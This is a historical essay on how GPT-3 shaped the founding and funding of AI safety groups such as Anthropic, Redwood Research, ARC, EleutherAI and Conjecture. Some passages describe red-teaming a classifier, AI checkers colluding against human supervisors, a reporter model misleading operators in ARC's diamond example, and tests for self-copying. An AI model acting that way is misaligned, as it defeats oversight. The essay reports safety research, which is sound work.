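In May 2021, Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems. It wanted to make them more reliable, develop tools for understanding how they work, and find better ways to use human feedback in training. All of these aims predated Anthropic. Christiano's team at OpenAI had been training language models on human feedback, and Olah had studied the inner workings of networks that recognize images. Anthropic combined these kinds of research in one company that also trained its own large models.

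Amodei thought this combination was necessary. In his conversation with Midha, he said that theorists who worked on safety separately from AI development had not been very successful. He expected the best safety methods to require capable AI, because as models improve, they can help people judge the safety of other models and explain how those models work. Critics reply that companies that build such systems to study them also speed up the race to develop AI.

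By the time of its second funding round, Anthropic had about 40 employees and a first set of results. Olah and his colleagues were trying to reverse-engineer language models, which means working out the steps by which a network turns its input into a prediction. They began with toy models that had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, so researchers could have started this simplest part of the work even if GPT-3 had never existed. The team then looked for the same mechanisms in larger models and believed they had begun to explain how those models recognize and continue patterns in a prompt.

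Training a model to be helpful and harmless depended more on size. Anthropic first tried simple methods, such as prompts that described a helpful assistant, and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its largest models in this work had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3 but about 35 times as many as GPT-2. The team found that the training made small models worse at some standard tests, while larger models did as well as before or better. A group that could experiment only on models the size of GPT-2 might have concluded that safety training always makes models perform much worse.

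Anthropic also studied abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, such as the jump in arithmetic that Brown and colleagues had reported in GPT-3. This research required large models almost by definition, because small ones would not show these abilities. Anthropic used the results to argue for studying safety in large models. The company had commercial reasons to reach that conclusion, since it was raising $580 million to build larger models, but GPT-3's arithmetic scores did show that experiments on smaller versions of the model could miss important abilities.

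## Why Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center were founded

Redwood Research and ARC started in Berkeley in 2021 as nonprofits devoted to alignment. Paul Christiano ran ARC and sat on Redwood's board. Neither planned to train its own large models, so they did not need the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic needed. Their founders were less involved in the disputes at OpenAI, which makes it easier to examine whether GPT-3 itself led them to act.

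### How Redwood started

Redwood grew out of another project that Buck Shlegeris and some colleagues had been running. In mid-2021, they dropped it and turned to experiments on AI systems, according to *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recorded about four years later. Greenblatt began working with Redwood only at the end of 2021, so the account of the founding is Shlegeris's alone.

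Redwood began with six or seven people, some of whom had other responsibilities, and had ten by October 2021. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, had a doctorate in physics and had published some machine learning papers. Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had spent about three years as a software engineer and two as a researcher at MIRI. Bill Zito was the chief operating officer. Another employee, Daniel Ziegler, had worked on GPT-3 and several alignment projects at OpenAI. The board members were Thomas, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

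That October, Shlegeris and his colleagues answered public questions about Redwood. They wanted to do alignment research that would not happen elsewhere, and Shlegeris argued that an organization with no other purpose could more easily stay focused on the important problems. He guessed that about 100 people worldwide worked on alignment because of extreme risks, and that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed.

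Shlegeris later recalled that MIRI had more or less given up on the research he had been doing there. He also recalled that some graduate students were worried about AI taking over, but their supervisors usually were not, or had not thought much about the arguments. In December 2021, Redwood ran a three-week machine learning course for about 40 people. Shlegeris said about 70% of the motivation for the course was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them well.

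Redwood initially planned to double its technical staff every six months. When Greenblatt asked why, Shlegeris said that plenty of funding was available and talented people were arriving. Effective altruism was becoming better known, FTX was near its peak, and AI was getting more attention. GPT-3 may have contributed to that attention, but Shlegeris did not mention the model, and most of his reasons had little to do with what language models could do.

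GPT-3 came up in the October 2021 discussion, in a joke about whether a text model was writing Redwood's answers and in a description of Ziegler's experience. Shlegeris did not give it as a reason for starting Redwood, either in his answers there or in his later history of the founding. This is only moderately strong evidence that GPT-3 did not influence the founding, because people who worked with language models every day may have taken its influence for granted. Redwood also said that it generally focused on prosaic alignment. GPT-3 had made that approach look more sensible, even if it did not persuade these people to adopt it.

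### The injury experiment

Redwood's first project was to make a language model continue fan fiction without ever describing an injury. A generator, which the team had fine-tuned on fiction, read a few sentences and wrote a possible continuation. A second network, the classifier, then estimated how likely the continuation was to describe someone getting hurt. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system threw the text away and the generator tried again, so the system's reliability depended on the classifier's accuracy.

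To improve the classifier, Redwood hired contractors to look for passages in which someone was injured but the classifier gave a low score. The team trained the classifier on these mistakes and asked the contractors to fool it again, a process called adversarial training. Redwood also sped up the contractors' work with software that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

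The injuries were a stand-in for a catastrophe. People may one day need to be nearly certain that a powerful AI system will never do some terrible thing, even though they can't define that thing precisely. Injuries in fiction are also hard to define. A writer can describe one without words like "blood" or "wound", but a human reader will usually recognize it.

The project was close to something Christiano had recently asked for. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread he opened on 30 April 2021, he said he wanted more work on "unrestricted adversarial examples". Most research on adversarial attacks lets an attacker make only tiny changes to an input, such as altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, but an unrestricted attacker may submit anything. Christiano thought progress would require a large investment in labeled data, which academics might reasonably avoid, and he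 wanted someone to treat the problem as a job that simply had to get done. Redwood had the money and staff to try this.

Shlegeris did not expect the same procedure to work on systems more capable than people, because human contractors could no longer find all the failures. He thought researchers should learn to do the simple version before trying methods in which other AI systems help with the search. Those methods may also fail, even with a well-trained checker, if the system doing the work and the system checking it can cooperate against their human supervisors.

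NeurIPS accepted the team's paper in 2022. Contractors using the software needed an average of 13 minutes to find a passage that fooled the classifier before adversarial training, and 26 minutes afterwards. Without the software, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The training did not worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary text, but an attacker could still expect to fool it within an hour.

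The team had wanted a system with no failures that anyone could find, but in September 2022 the team acknowledged that it had fallen well short. The system still produced some descriptions of injuries even when nobody was trying to trick it. Redwood's first public account of the results had made them sound more impressive, and Karnofsky was among those who objected. The team then published a more cautious account and apologized. Shlegeris said he and his colleagues had felt pressure to look strong and competent, partly because they were competing with Anthropic for staff.

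Shlegeris and Greenblatt later judged the project harshly. Shlegeris thought it had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little effect on the field. Anthropic later built similar classifiers to stop its chatbots from helping with dangerous requests, but one of its researchers told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper hadn't influenced the work much. He wished Redwood had started with a project that took a month, so that the team would have lost less time to beginners' mistakes.

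### How large a model Redwood needed

The experiment would have made little sense with a model that could not write coherent fiction. Such a model's failures would have been mostly nonsense, and contractors would have had trouble deciding whether anyone in the story was hurt. In this sense, Redwood's agenda depended on the kind of language model that GPT-3 had made famous.

However, the generator was GPT-Neo, which had 2.7 billion parameters, less than twice as many as GPT-2 and about one sixty-fifth as many as GPT-3. A volunteer group called EleutherAI had released it in March 2021 as an open imitation of GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3, GPT-Neo was a model Redwood could download and retrain. GPT-3 therefore helped Redwood indirectly, by inspiring others to build a model that Redwood could use. But a determined team could probably have tried a cruder version of the experiment with GPT-2 in 2019.

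Redwood's second line of research, interpretability, is the study of how networks produce their outputs, and it needed even less scale. Redwood assigned some of its staff to it in late 2021, after Chris Olah's team at Anthropic had shared unpublished work. Redwood's best-known interpretability paper examined the smallest version of GPT-2. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The researchers traced which parts of the network identify the repeated name and select the other one. Greenblatt studied how models with only two to four layers chose between "is" and "was", and found many small, overlapping rules.

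By December 2022, Shlegeris had become much more pessimistic about this work. Redwood had developed a way to measure how much of a model's behavior an explanation accounts for, and explanations that had seemed good scored poorly. Some of the staff who had joined for interpretability left, and Redwood shrank to four full-time employees during 2023.

### Redwood's funding and its critics

In March 2023, a group of critics with contacts in the field published a long assessment of Redwood. They counted just over $21 million in funding so far:

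| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | About $10 million in 2021 and another $10 million in 2022 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.27 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $6.6 million awarded but never paid, so not in the total |

About two thirds of the $21 million was for Redwood itself. The rest was for Constellation, a large shared office that Redwood ran for several organizations, including Open Philanthropy and ARC.

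Redwood had almost no results when Open Philanthropy made the first grant, so the funder was mainly betting on the founders and their approach. Christiano had praised Redwood's sense of which problems mattered, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had praised the team's software engineering. Earlier that year, Cotra had called for experiments on existing language models, citing GPT-3 as an example. GPT-3 may therefore have made Open Philanthropy more willing to fund an organization like Redwood, even if it had little effect on Redwood's founders. The critics worried that Open Philanthropy's personal and professional ties to Redwood were too close for it to judge Redwood impartially. Karnofsky, for instance, helped lead Open Philanthropy and sat on Redwood's board.

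The critics mainly complained that Redwood had produced too little for its funding. They estimated that it received about 3.5 times as much as CHAI, the alignment center at Berkeley, which received around $3 million a year, and they did not think its output was 3.5 times better. The ratio appears to include the money for Constellation. Redwood's own operations received about $6.6 million a year from the 2022 grant, a little over twice CHAI's budget. The critics also acknowledged that the two had similar numbers of people working on extreme risks. Redwood paid much higher salaries. Its junior and mid-level engineers earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while academic researchers in the area earned $40,000 to $50,000.

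They also thought the injury project's failure was predictable. Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers resist adversarial attacks, with limited success, even though those attackers could make only tiny changes to an image. Redwood took on a harder version of the problem without a new idea or a senior machine learning researcher on staff.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that by this standard any ambitious research would look foolish after it failed. People had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been too slow to notice that its methods were not working. After the NeurIPS paper, the team spent several months on simpler versions before giving up, and he thought one or two months should have been enough. The critics answered that they,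 too, objected to Redwood's execution, not its choice of problem. Steinhardt had a stake in the work, but he and the critics agreed on the most important practical point, that more knowledge of earlier research would have saved Redwood time.

The dispute matters for estimating GPT-3's effect on AI safety. If GPT-3 helped Redwood raise $20 million, safety spending rose by that amount, but research output may have grown by much less.

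### Why Christiano left OpenAI

Christiano said in April 2021, and again in his interview with TIME, that he left OpenAI mainly to return to theory. He had written his doctorate on learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms learn from data, and he told TIME that he was naturally best at theoretical research. He had spent four years on experiments at OpenAI largely because hardly anyone was doing that work and he could help get it started.

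Christiano had also expected to return to theory eventually. He wrote that he would probably have left sooner if his colleague Geoffrey Irving had not departed first, leaving him to manage the alignment team. So he may already have been thinking of leaving when he advertised jobs on that team in October 2020.

Christiano thought GPT-3 had made safety experiments on language models more relevant, but three months later he stopped running them. He believed the field needed both experimental and theoretical research, and by then OpenAI had a team to continue the experiments. Jan Leike took over the team, and Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do that work. He may have left because he thought others could carry on the experiments, while nobody else was doing the research he did best.

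GPT-3 could have affected when Christiano left OpenAI. He said it was "not a complete coincidence" that he resigned at about the same time as the people who founded Anthropic. Many of the colleagues he talked to were leaving, which made OpenAI a less useful place for him. Their departure also forced OpenAI to reorganize its safety work, and it seemed a good time to change the management of his own team, though he admitted that this might have been a rationalization. If GPT-3 hastened the founding of Anthropic, it may also have hastened the founding of ARC, but only indirectly, through his colleagues' departures.

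He told TIME he had also thought "a little bit" about influencing policy. He expected AI companies to need outside pressure to behave responsibly, and believed people who did not work for them would have more credibility. Unlike Amodei, he did not complain publicly about OpenAI's leaders, the Microsoft deal or the API.

In the April 2021 thread, Christiano thought that current methods would eventually reach human-level ability with enough computing power, probably without another advance as large as those that had made deep learning practical. He gave a 70% chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years if all computers suddenly became a trillion times faster. But he expected diminishing returns from simply enlarging GPT-3, because a model a billion times larger would be learning mostly from the unpredictable part of text, at enormous expense. He expected developers to find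 a better method long before they reached that size.

Christiano gave these answers almost a year after GPT-3, so they can't show what he believed before it. But he had been writing about prosaic AGI since 2016 and had advised on the scaling laws paper, so even before GPT-3 he had probably encountered the idea that scaling might be enough to reach AGI.

### ARC's first problem

In April 2021, Paul Christiano wrote that he was optimistic that theory would bring large improvements in alignment within a few years and that leading companies would use them. He was more guarded in his question-and-answer thread, where he saw about an even chance that anyone could find an algorithm that looked, on paper, as if it should align powerful AI systems. He said most people he knew doubted it but were happy for him to try.

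In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's first major report, on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* describes the aim as finding a method that makes an AI system honestly communicate what it knows.

The report illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors, locks and other machinery. A camera lets people see the diamond. Before the system acts, it predicts what the camera will show, and its operators approve the plan if the predicted video shows the diamond still in place. But suppose that under one plan a thief will steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The video will still appear to show the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the system may have to work out what the thief will do, in which case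 its internal calculations contain the information that the diamond will be gone.

The operators could try to get at this information by training another network, a "reporter", to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They would train it on cases in which they knew the answer. The trouble is that the reporter could learn to do either of two things:

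- It could translate what the system knows into plain language.
- It could predict what a person watching the video would say.

The translator and the imitator of human judgment give the same answer in every case that people understand correctly, so the training examples can't distinguish between them. When the thief uses the photograph, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the imitator answers that it is safe. The operators can't supply training examples for cases like this, which are the ones where they most need the reporter.

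ARC looked for a solution by argument. A researcher proposed a way of training the reporter, then tried to describe a plausible situation in which the reporter would still learn to imitate human judgment. Any such situation, even an unlikely one, meant the proposal needed revision. ARC used this demanding standard to find methods that would keep working as AI systems became more capable. The procedure required no large model and hardly any computing power.

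Cotra's example of GPT-3 giving medical advice was a modest real case of the same problem. But Christiano traced his research back through earlier ideas about supervising AI systems, the first of which he had published about six years before. He would probably have reached a similar problem without GPT-3.

The theory has not advanced as fast as some people hoped. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled thinking around the beginning of 2022 that ARC might make great progress within months and leave the field with a good solution to alignment.

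### ARC's size, funding and evaluations

ARC remained tiny. In April 2021, Christiano hoped to hire about two researchers by the end of the year. If things went well, he expected the staff to double every one or two years and eventually to pass ten. That December he was also a board member at Ought and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, according to AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI safety research. So the same few people were founding, advising and helping to fund several of the new organizations.

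By July 2022, ARC had received just over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page. That was little more than 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave Redwood in 2021 and 2022. ARC also had other funding. Early in 2022, it awarded $274,000 in prizes, more than Open Philanthropy had given it, in a contest for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge. The FTX Foundation gave ARC another $1.25 million. After FTX collapsed, ARC said that this money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would return it.

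In 2022, ARC began a very different project under Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and had attended Redwood's machine learning course. Her team, ARC Evals, tested whether language models had dangerous abilities, such as acquiring money and computing power or copying themselves to other machines without human help. The team tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and concluded that the model could not yet do these things on its own.

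Christiano told TIME that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted such tests anyway, although it helped that he was on good terms with people at both companies. ARC Evals became a separate organization in 2023, named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Christiano's work moved closer to policy, as he had hoped it might when he left OpenAI. MATS's *Paul Christiano* profile lists him as ARC's executive director and a technical advisor to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

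### Comparing the two

Redwood's first project required a language model that could write a believable story, whereas Christiano could have worked on the diamond problem, ARC's first project, without any model. ARC's later evaluations needed capable models even more than Redwood's research did, but they began more than a year after ARC was founded, so they can't explain why Christiano started it.

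A research agenda that depends on language models is weak evidence that GPT-3 led anyone to found an organization. Redwood's founders chose the injury project after they had decided to switch to alignment experiments, and Shlegeris recalled that decision as mainly a response to available people, available money and a lack of good places to work. Without GPT-3, they might have started a similar group to study models closer in size to GPT-2. It would probably have looked less urgent to donors, and a first grant of $10 million would have been harder to justify. Christiano already wanted to return to theory and needed little money to do it, so the most likely difference for ARC is its founding date. He might have left OpenAI a little later, or even earlier if someone else had been available to run his team.

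## Other safety organizations founded from 2020 to 2022

EleutherAI owed more to GPT-3 than any other group founded in these years. Its volunteers came together in July 2020 to build their own version of the model, and some of them later started Conjecture, a company that works on alignment. The founders of the other groups mostly gave reasons for starting them that had little to do with GPT-3.

### How EleutherAI began

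In the summer of 2020, Connor Leahy was stuck at home because of the pandemic and spent time on Discord, a chat service, with other people interested in machine learning. He saw a paper that seemed to make training very large models feasible, and joked that it would be fun to try. Someone replied that they should actually do it. Leahy, Sid Black, Leo Gao and a few others set up their own Discord server, which they first called LibreAI. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

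EleutherAI's members gave different accounts of their motives. In a history written for the group's first anniversary, EleutherAI (2021) called safety research "always a primary motivation". But about a year later, in the Open Source Initiative's podcast *Episode 3*, Leahy said the project had started as more of a joke, and that its members only later asked whether it was a good idea. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, an interview from around January 2021, Leahy already said that he wanted academics to have access to such models and EleutherAI to do its own safety research on them. So safety was one of the group's stated aims within about six months, although it may not have been why people came together in July.

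Stella Biderman, who later reorganized EleutherAI as a nonprofit, told the US Senate that its founders had expected technologies like GPT-3 to be the future of AI. They thought OpenAI was holding back research on the model's abilities, limitations and biases by not releasing it.

Leahy had thought about the risks before GPT-3. As an undergraduate in 2019, he tried to reproduce GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, until people from MIRI persuaded him that this would set a bad precedent. He waited until OpenAI had released its own model. (His copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version of GPT-2.)

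Other members became interested in safety only after they joined. Shivanshu Purohit, a machine learning engineer, was annoyed that he hadn't received access to OpenAI's API and was curious whether a group on Discord could copy GPT-3. He wrote in the anniversary history that EleutherAI had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time. Leahy said in 2022 that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, and that four of them had gone into alignment. Leahy had an interest in showing that the project had helped, but his claim fits what is known about where several of them went.

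EleutherAI's volunteers had very little money. Google lent them specialized chips through a program for researchers, and they compiled about 800 gigabytes of text, which they called the Pile. In January 2021, a cloud computing company called CoreWeave offered them processors at no charge if they published the finished model. In March they released GPT-Neo, the model Redwood used, and in June they released a model with 6 billion parameters. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed GPT-NeoX-20B, their largest model of this period, until February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

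### The argument for releasing large models

EleutherAI defended its plans in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, published in June 2021. It thought the first transformative AI might be a much larger version of a Transformer like GPT-3. If so, researchers could learn about its dangers from existing models. These were not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and GPT-3 had been around for a year without causing one.

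Some of this research requires a copy of the model, because researchers who study its inner workings need its parameters, and OpenAI's API gave them only its output. They also need a fairly large model, because some abilities hardly appear in small ones. Few academics could afford to train such a model, but running one that somebody else has trained is far cheaper.

EleutherAI also argued that secrecy could no longer achieve much. It claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that the method was simple enough for anyone with enough money to copy. EleutherAI expected nearly all the harm to come from a small number of very dangerous actors, and thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that people had learned to live with faked photographs without banning the software.

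EleutherAI said it would keep a model with a quadrillion parameters private, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

The evidence on whether the releases helped safety research is mixed. Redwood used GPT-Neo, and other researchers used the 6-billion-parameter model to study how a network stores facts and how to edit them. But EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, and reported receiving no serious requests. Its Pythia models, designed to show how models of different sizes develop during training, got a better response in December 2022. Within a week, two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI. The largest Pythia model had only 13 billion parameters, so EleutherAI may have helped researchers more by designing models for their experiments than by trying to match GPT-3's size.

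EleutherAI's argument about secrecy was that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the volunteers had skilled engineers and free hardware, and after 19 months they had a model a ninth the size of GPT-3. OpenAI's secrecy was only a small part of their difficulty. By one later estimate, they would have finished about two months sooner if OpenAI had published its training code. The main obstacle was the cost of computing, and releasing a trained model removes that obstacle for everyone, including people who want to misuse the model. EleutherAI's reply depends on the assumption, which it did not test, that such people would do little harm compared with governments and other wealthy actors.

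Others objected that EleutherAI would speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open collective would be hard to control. In 2023, the critics who had assessed Redwood argued that this had more or less happened. CoreWeave used EleutherAI's models to sell a text-generation service. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's server. The critics concluded that EleutherAI had mostly failed in its safety aims and accelerated AI development. They would have preferred it to give vetted researchers access first.

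They also acknowledged that its models had enabled some valuable safety research, and that people still disagreed about whether such releases did more good than harm. Leahy said in 2022 that releasing the 6-billion-parameter model might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was.

### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

EleutherAI's members gladly did the interesting work for free, but often left the dull work undone. This became a bigger problem as pandemic restrictions eased and people had less spare time. In late 2021, Nat Friedman, then chief executive of GitHub, offered to help. He donated money to EleutherAI and asked Leahy whether he had ever considered starting a company. Leahy had been thinking about it since EleutherAI's early days.

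Connor Leahy founded Conjecture in London with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company developing software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. They announced it in April 2022 in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. They wrote that they expected short timelines, generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, and thought the first AGI would probably use existing kinds of machine learning. When a reader asked what they meant by the scaling hypothesis, another user replied with a link to Gwern's essay. Leahy later said that even a 30% chance of AGI within five years would justify acting as if it would happen.

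Chin lists Conjecture's first three research directions in *Conjecture (org)*: new ways of thinking about large language models, methods for understanding the inner workings of large networks, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, including Friedman and Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders chose a for-profit company because they thought it would let them raise money faster, and they kept control of the board. Leahy believed that existing language models such as GPT-3 had made many profitable products possible, so Conjecture could earn money without building more powerful ones. The critics doubted that this would last because they expected investors to push for better products, which might require larger models. They also thought Conjecture's early research was weak. Conjecture called their assessment a hit piece.

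Conjecture was much more secretive than EleutherAI. Its staff kept their models and research private by default, and published them only after an internal review. Leahy expected that people trying to make language models safer would sometimes discover how to make them more capable. He said EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything, but an open group of volunteers had struggled to keep dangerous ideas from spreading.

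By the spring of 2022, EleutherAI had lost so many active members that some of those who remained wondered whether the group would survive. Several of its alignment researchers had gone to Conjecture, and Gao had joined OpenAI to continue his alignment work.

Conjecture is probably the strongest example of a safety organization that would not have existed without GPT-3. Its founders met most of their early staff through an attempt to replicate the model, which also attracted Friedman's attention. Leahy might have gone into alignment anyway, since he had been talking to people at MIRI in 2019, but he would not have had this team or the same experience training large models.

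### The Fund for Alignment Research and Aligned AI

People from CHAI and other university groups founded the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) after noticing that academics and independent researchers wanted more help but had no easy way to hire anyone, while many people who wanted to work on AI safety could not find a way to do so. FAR hired engineers, research assistants and communication specialists to work on other researchers' projects, according to its job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022).

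Researchers would have had this problem without GPT-3, but language models helped determine what FAR worked on. Open Philanthropy gave it $425,800 so that Ethan Perez could hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models, and later added $463,693 for the same research. Open Philanthropy dated its first support to October 2021. It had asked for proposals on aligning language models that year, so GPT-3 may have influenced FAR more through Open Philanthropy than through FAR's founders. FAR also supported projects that did not involve language models, including attacks on programs that play Go.

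Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI in Oxford in February 2022. In a question-and-answer post that March, Armstrong called "value extrapolation" the central unsolved problem in AI safety. This is the problem of how an AI system that has learned what people want in familiar situations can work out what they would want in unfamiliar ones. Armstrong thought the problem was neglected and that he and his colleagues had made progress on it. He mentioned GPT-3 in the post only to joke that it would not be invited to answer questions.

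Gorman said they had chosen to form a company partly because somebody had to get alignment methods to developers other than DeepMind and OpenAI. They planned to start by selling ways to make existing systems behave more safely, such as having software ask for guidance when its instructions are ambiguous. Some readers of Armstrong's *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) asked what had changed, since he had been working on similar ideas for years. Armstrong discussed the theory and how someone might test it in his replies, but did not mention any recent advance in language models.

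### Training programs and other new groups

Three more groups started in 2022. Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher from Berkeley, founded the Center for AI Safety, which combined research with efforts to bring more people into the field. Apart Research organized short research competitions. Encultured AI, founded by Andrew Critch and Nick Hay, planned to build a video game in which researchers could test alignment ideas.

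Two training programs had begun by then. AGI Safety Fundamentals was an online course that grew out of the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, and used a reading list by Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI. SERI MATS, which began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, paired newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. EleutherAI taught a modified version of Ngo's course to its newer members, and Conjecture helped host SERI MATS participants in London.

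These programs could help people interested in AI safety start careers in it, whatever had caused their interest. GPT-3 may have encouraged some people to apply, but effective altruism's recruiting may have done so too.

### The reasons they gave

The table lists the organizations in roughly the order they started. The last column shows whether the founders named language models as a reason for starting the organization, or only planned to study them. A dash means that the evidence is inconclusive.

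| Organization | Start | Founders' background | First known funder | First agenda | Stated reason | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | July 2020 | Software, hobby projects | Google, with free computing | Copy GPT-3 and release the result | Open access and safety research | A reason |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | Effective altruism in Cambridge; OpenAI | – | Online course | Introduce people to the field | – |
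| SERI MATS | Late 2021 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | – | Research training with mentors | Train new researchers | – |
| FAR | By October 2021 | CHAI and other university groups | Open Philanthropy | Staff for other researchers' projects | Researchers could not easily hire | Object of study |
| Conjecture | Late 2021 | EleutherAI; cryptocurrency software | Private investors | Understanding language models | Short timelines and the scaling hypothesis | A reason |
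| Aligned AI | February 2022 | Future of Humanity Institute | – | Value extrapolation | A central problem was neglected | Absent |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Berkeley | – | Research and training | – | – |
| Apart Research | 2022 | – | – | Research competitions | – | – |
| Encultured AI | 2022 | CHAI | – | A video game for testing alignment | – | – |

Only EleutherAI and Conjecture named language models as a reason for their founding. Leahy and Black co-founded both, so the two organizations are closer to one example of GPT-3's influence than to two independent ones.

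The stated reasons also need some caution because most come from attempts to recruit staff or raise money. FAR described its purpose in job advertisements, so it emphasized a shortage of staff. Conjecture wanted engineers who could train large models, so it had reason to stress the importance of those models. Armstrong's announcement set aside the arguments that AI was dangerous and concentrated on the merits of his company's approach. GPT-3 could have made those arguments seem more urgent to him without his mentioning it in the post.

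Organizations that failed early are also mostly missing. If EleutherAI had closed during its lull in 2022, its members might never have written their later account of how volunteers drifted away. Refine, an incubator for alignment researchers that Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture, apparently missed its goals, and people know this largely because Shimi wrote about it afterwards. Anyone who read about GPT-3, tried to start a safety group and gave up after a few months probably left no written account.

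## What philanthropists gave to AI safety from 2019 to 2022

Philanthropists gave considerably more to AI safety in 2022 than in 2019. But their giving was already growing before GPT-3, and much of the new money came from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call for research proposals is the best evidence that language models influenced a funder.

### Recorded sums by year

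The table combines technical and policy work, as most grant records do. Open Philanthropy's figures for 2019 to 2021 are sums of individual grants and are lower limits. Its figure for 2022 is the sum of 47 AI grants, the smallest of which was about $28,000.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Other funders and large gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | At least $57 million, of which $55 million was for one policy institute | – |
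| 2020 | $2.3 million for doctoral fellowships, and 17 grants wholly or partly for policy work | – |
| 2021 | At least $24 million, including $12 million for CHAI and $9.4 million for Redwood | $19.6 million in two gifts to MIRI; $665 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2022 | About $72 million | About $32 million awarded by the FTX Future Fund up to August |
| All four years | At least $156 million | At most $23 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $6 million from the Long-Term Future Fund |

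The last two figures are totals minus 2023 grants. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese put the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants since 2019 at about $53 million, of which about $30 million came in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent about $10 million on AI since 2017, including $4.3 million in 2023. Both funds therefore gave much less than Open Philanthropy in the years when the new organizations started.

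### How grant records can mislead

Open Philanthropy records a multi-year grant in full under the date of the award. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives January 2019 as the date of a $55 million grant to the policy institute CSET, which had five years to spend it. Spreading the grant evenly over those years lowers the minimum for 2019 from $57 million to $13 million and adds $11 million each to 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, dates CHAI's grant of almost $12 million to January 2021 in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That grant also covered five years, so it was worth about $2.4 million a year. 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2019 is $40 million, which is less than the CSET grant alone, so it must have made a similar adjustment or left CSET out.

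Policy and technical work are hard to separate because some grants paid for both. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, Open Philanthropy guessed what share of each grant had supported governance and sorted the grants into three groups: less than 35%, 35–90% and more than 90%. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI fell in the middle group.

For 2022, estimates of Open Philanthropy's technical grants range from $25 million to $62 million. The low figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in October 2023. The high figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which excludes policy work and tests of AI systems but classifies most grants by title alone. It almost certainly includes a $13.3 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study trends in AI and their effects, because the total would be hard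 to reach without it. Open Philanthropy had classified an earlier grant to the university as "more than 90% governance". Counting the new grant as policy too would lower the high estimate to about $49 million.

Cotra's figure is lower still, probably because another team at Open Philanthropy paid for much of the training of new researchers. Open Philanthropy's database lists about $5 million in 2022 for the SERI MATS program, for instance. Redwood's second grant and the awards from the 2021 call alone add up to $25 million.

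Labels can cause even larger errors. The downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database kept only one label for each grant, and many AI grants, including one of more than $13 million, appeared there under "longtermism", the broader heading for work on humanity's long-run future. This helps explain why a reader of Maule's *Historical EA funding data* calculated in 2022 that FTX had given about ten times as much for AI that year as Open Philanthropy, $20 million compared with $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy also published its grants months after making them, so totals for a recent year were always too low.

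Funders also give money to each other. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, and McAleese subtracted such transfers to avoid counting them twice. Counting only the grants Open Philanthropy labels as AI, however, undercounts its support for AI safety. In February 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $7.8 million to EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, and filed the grant under the growth of effective altruism.

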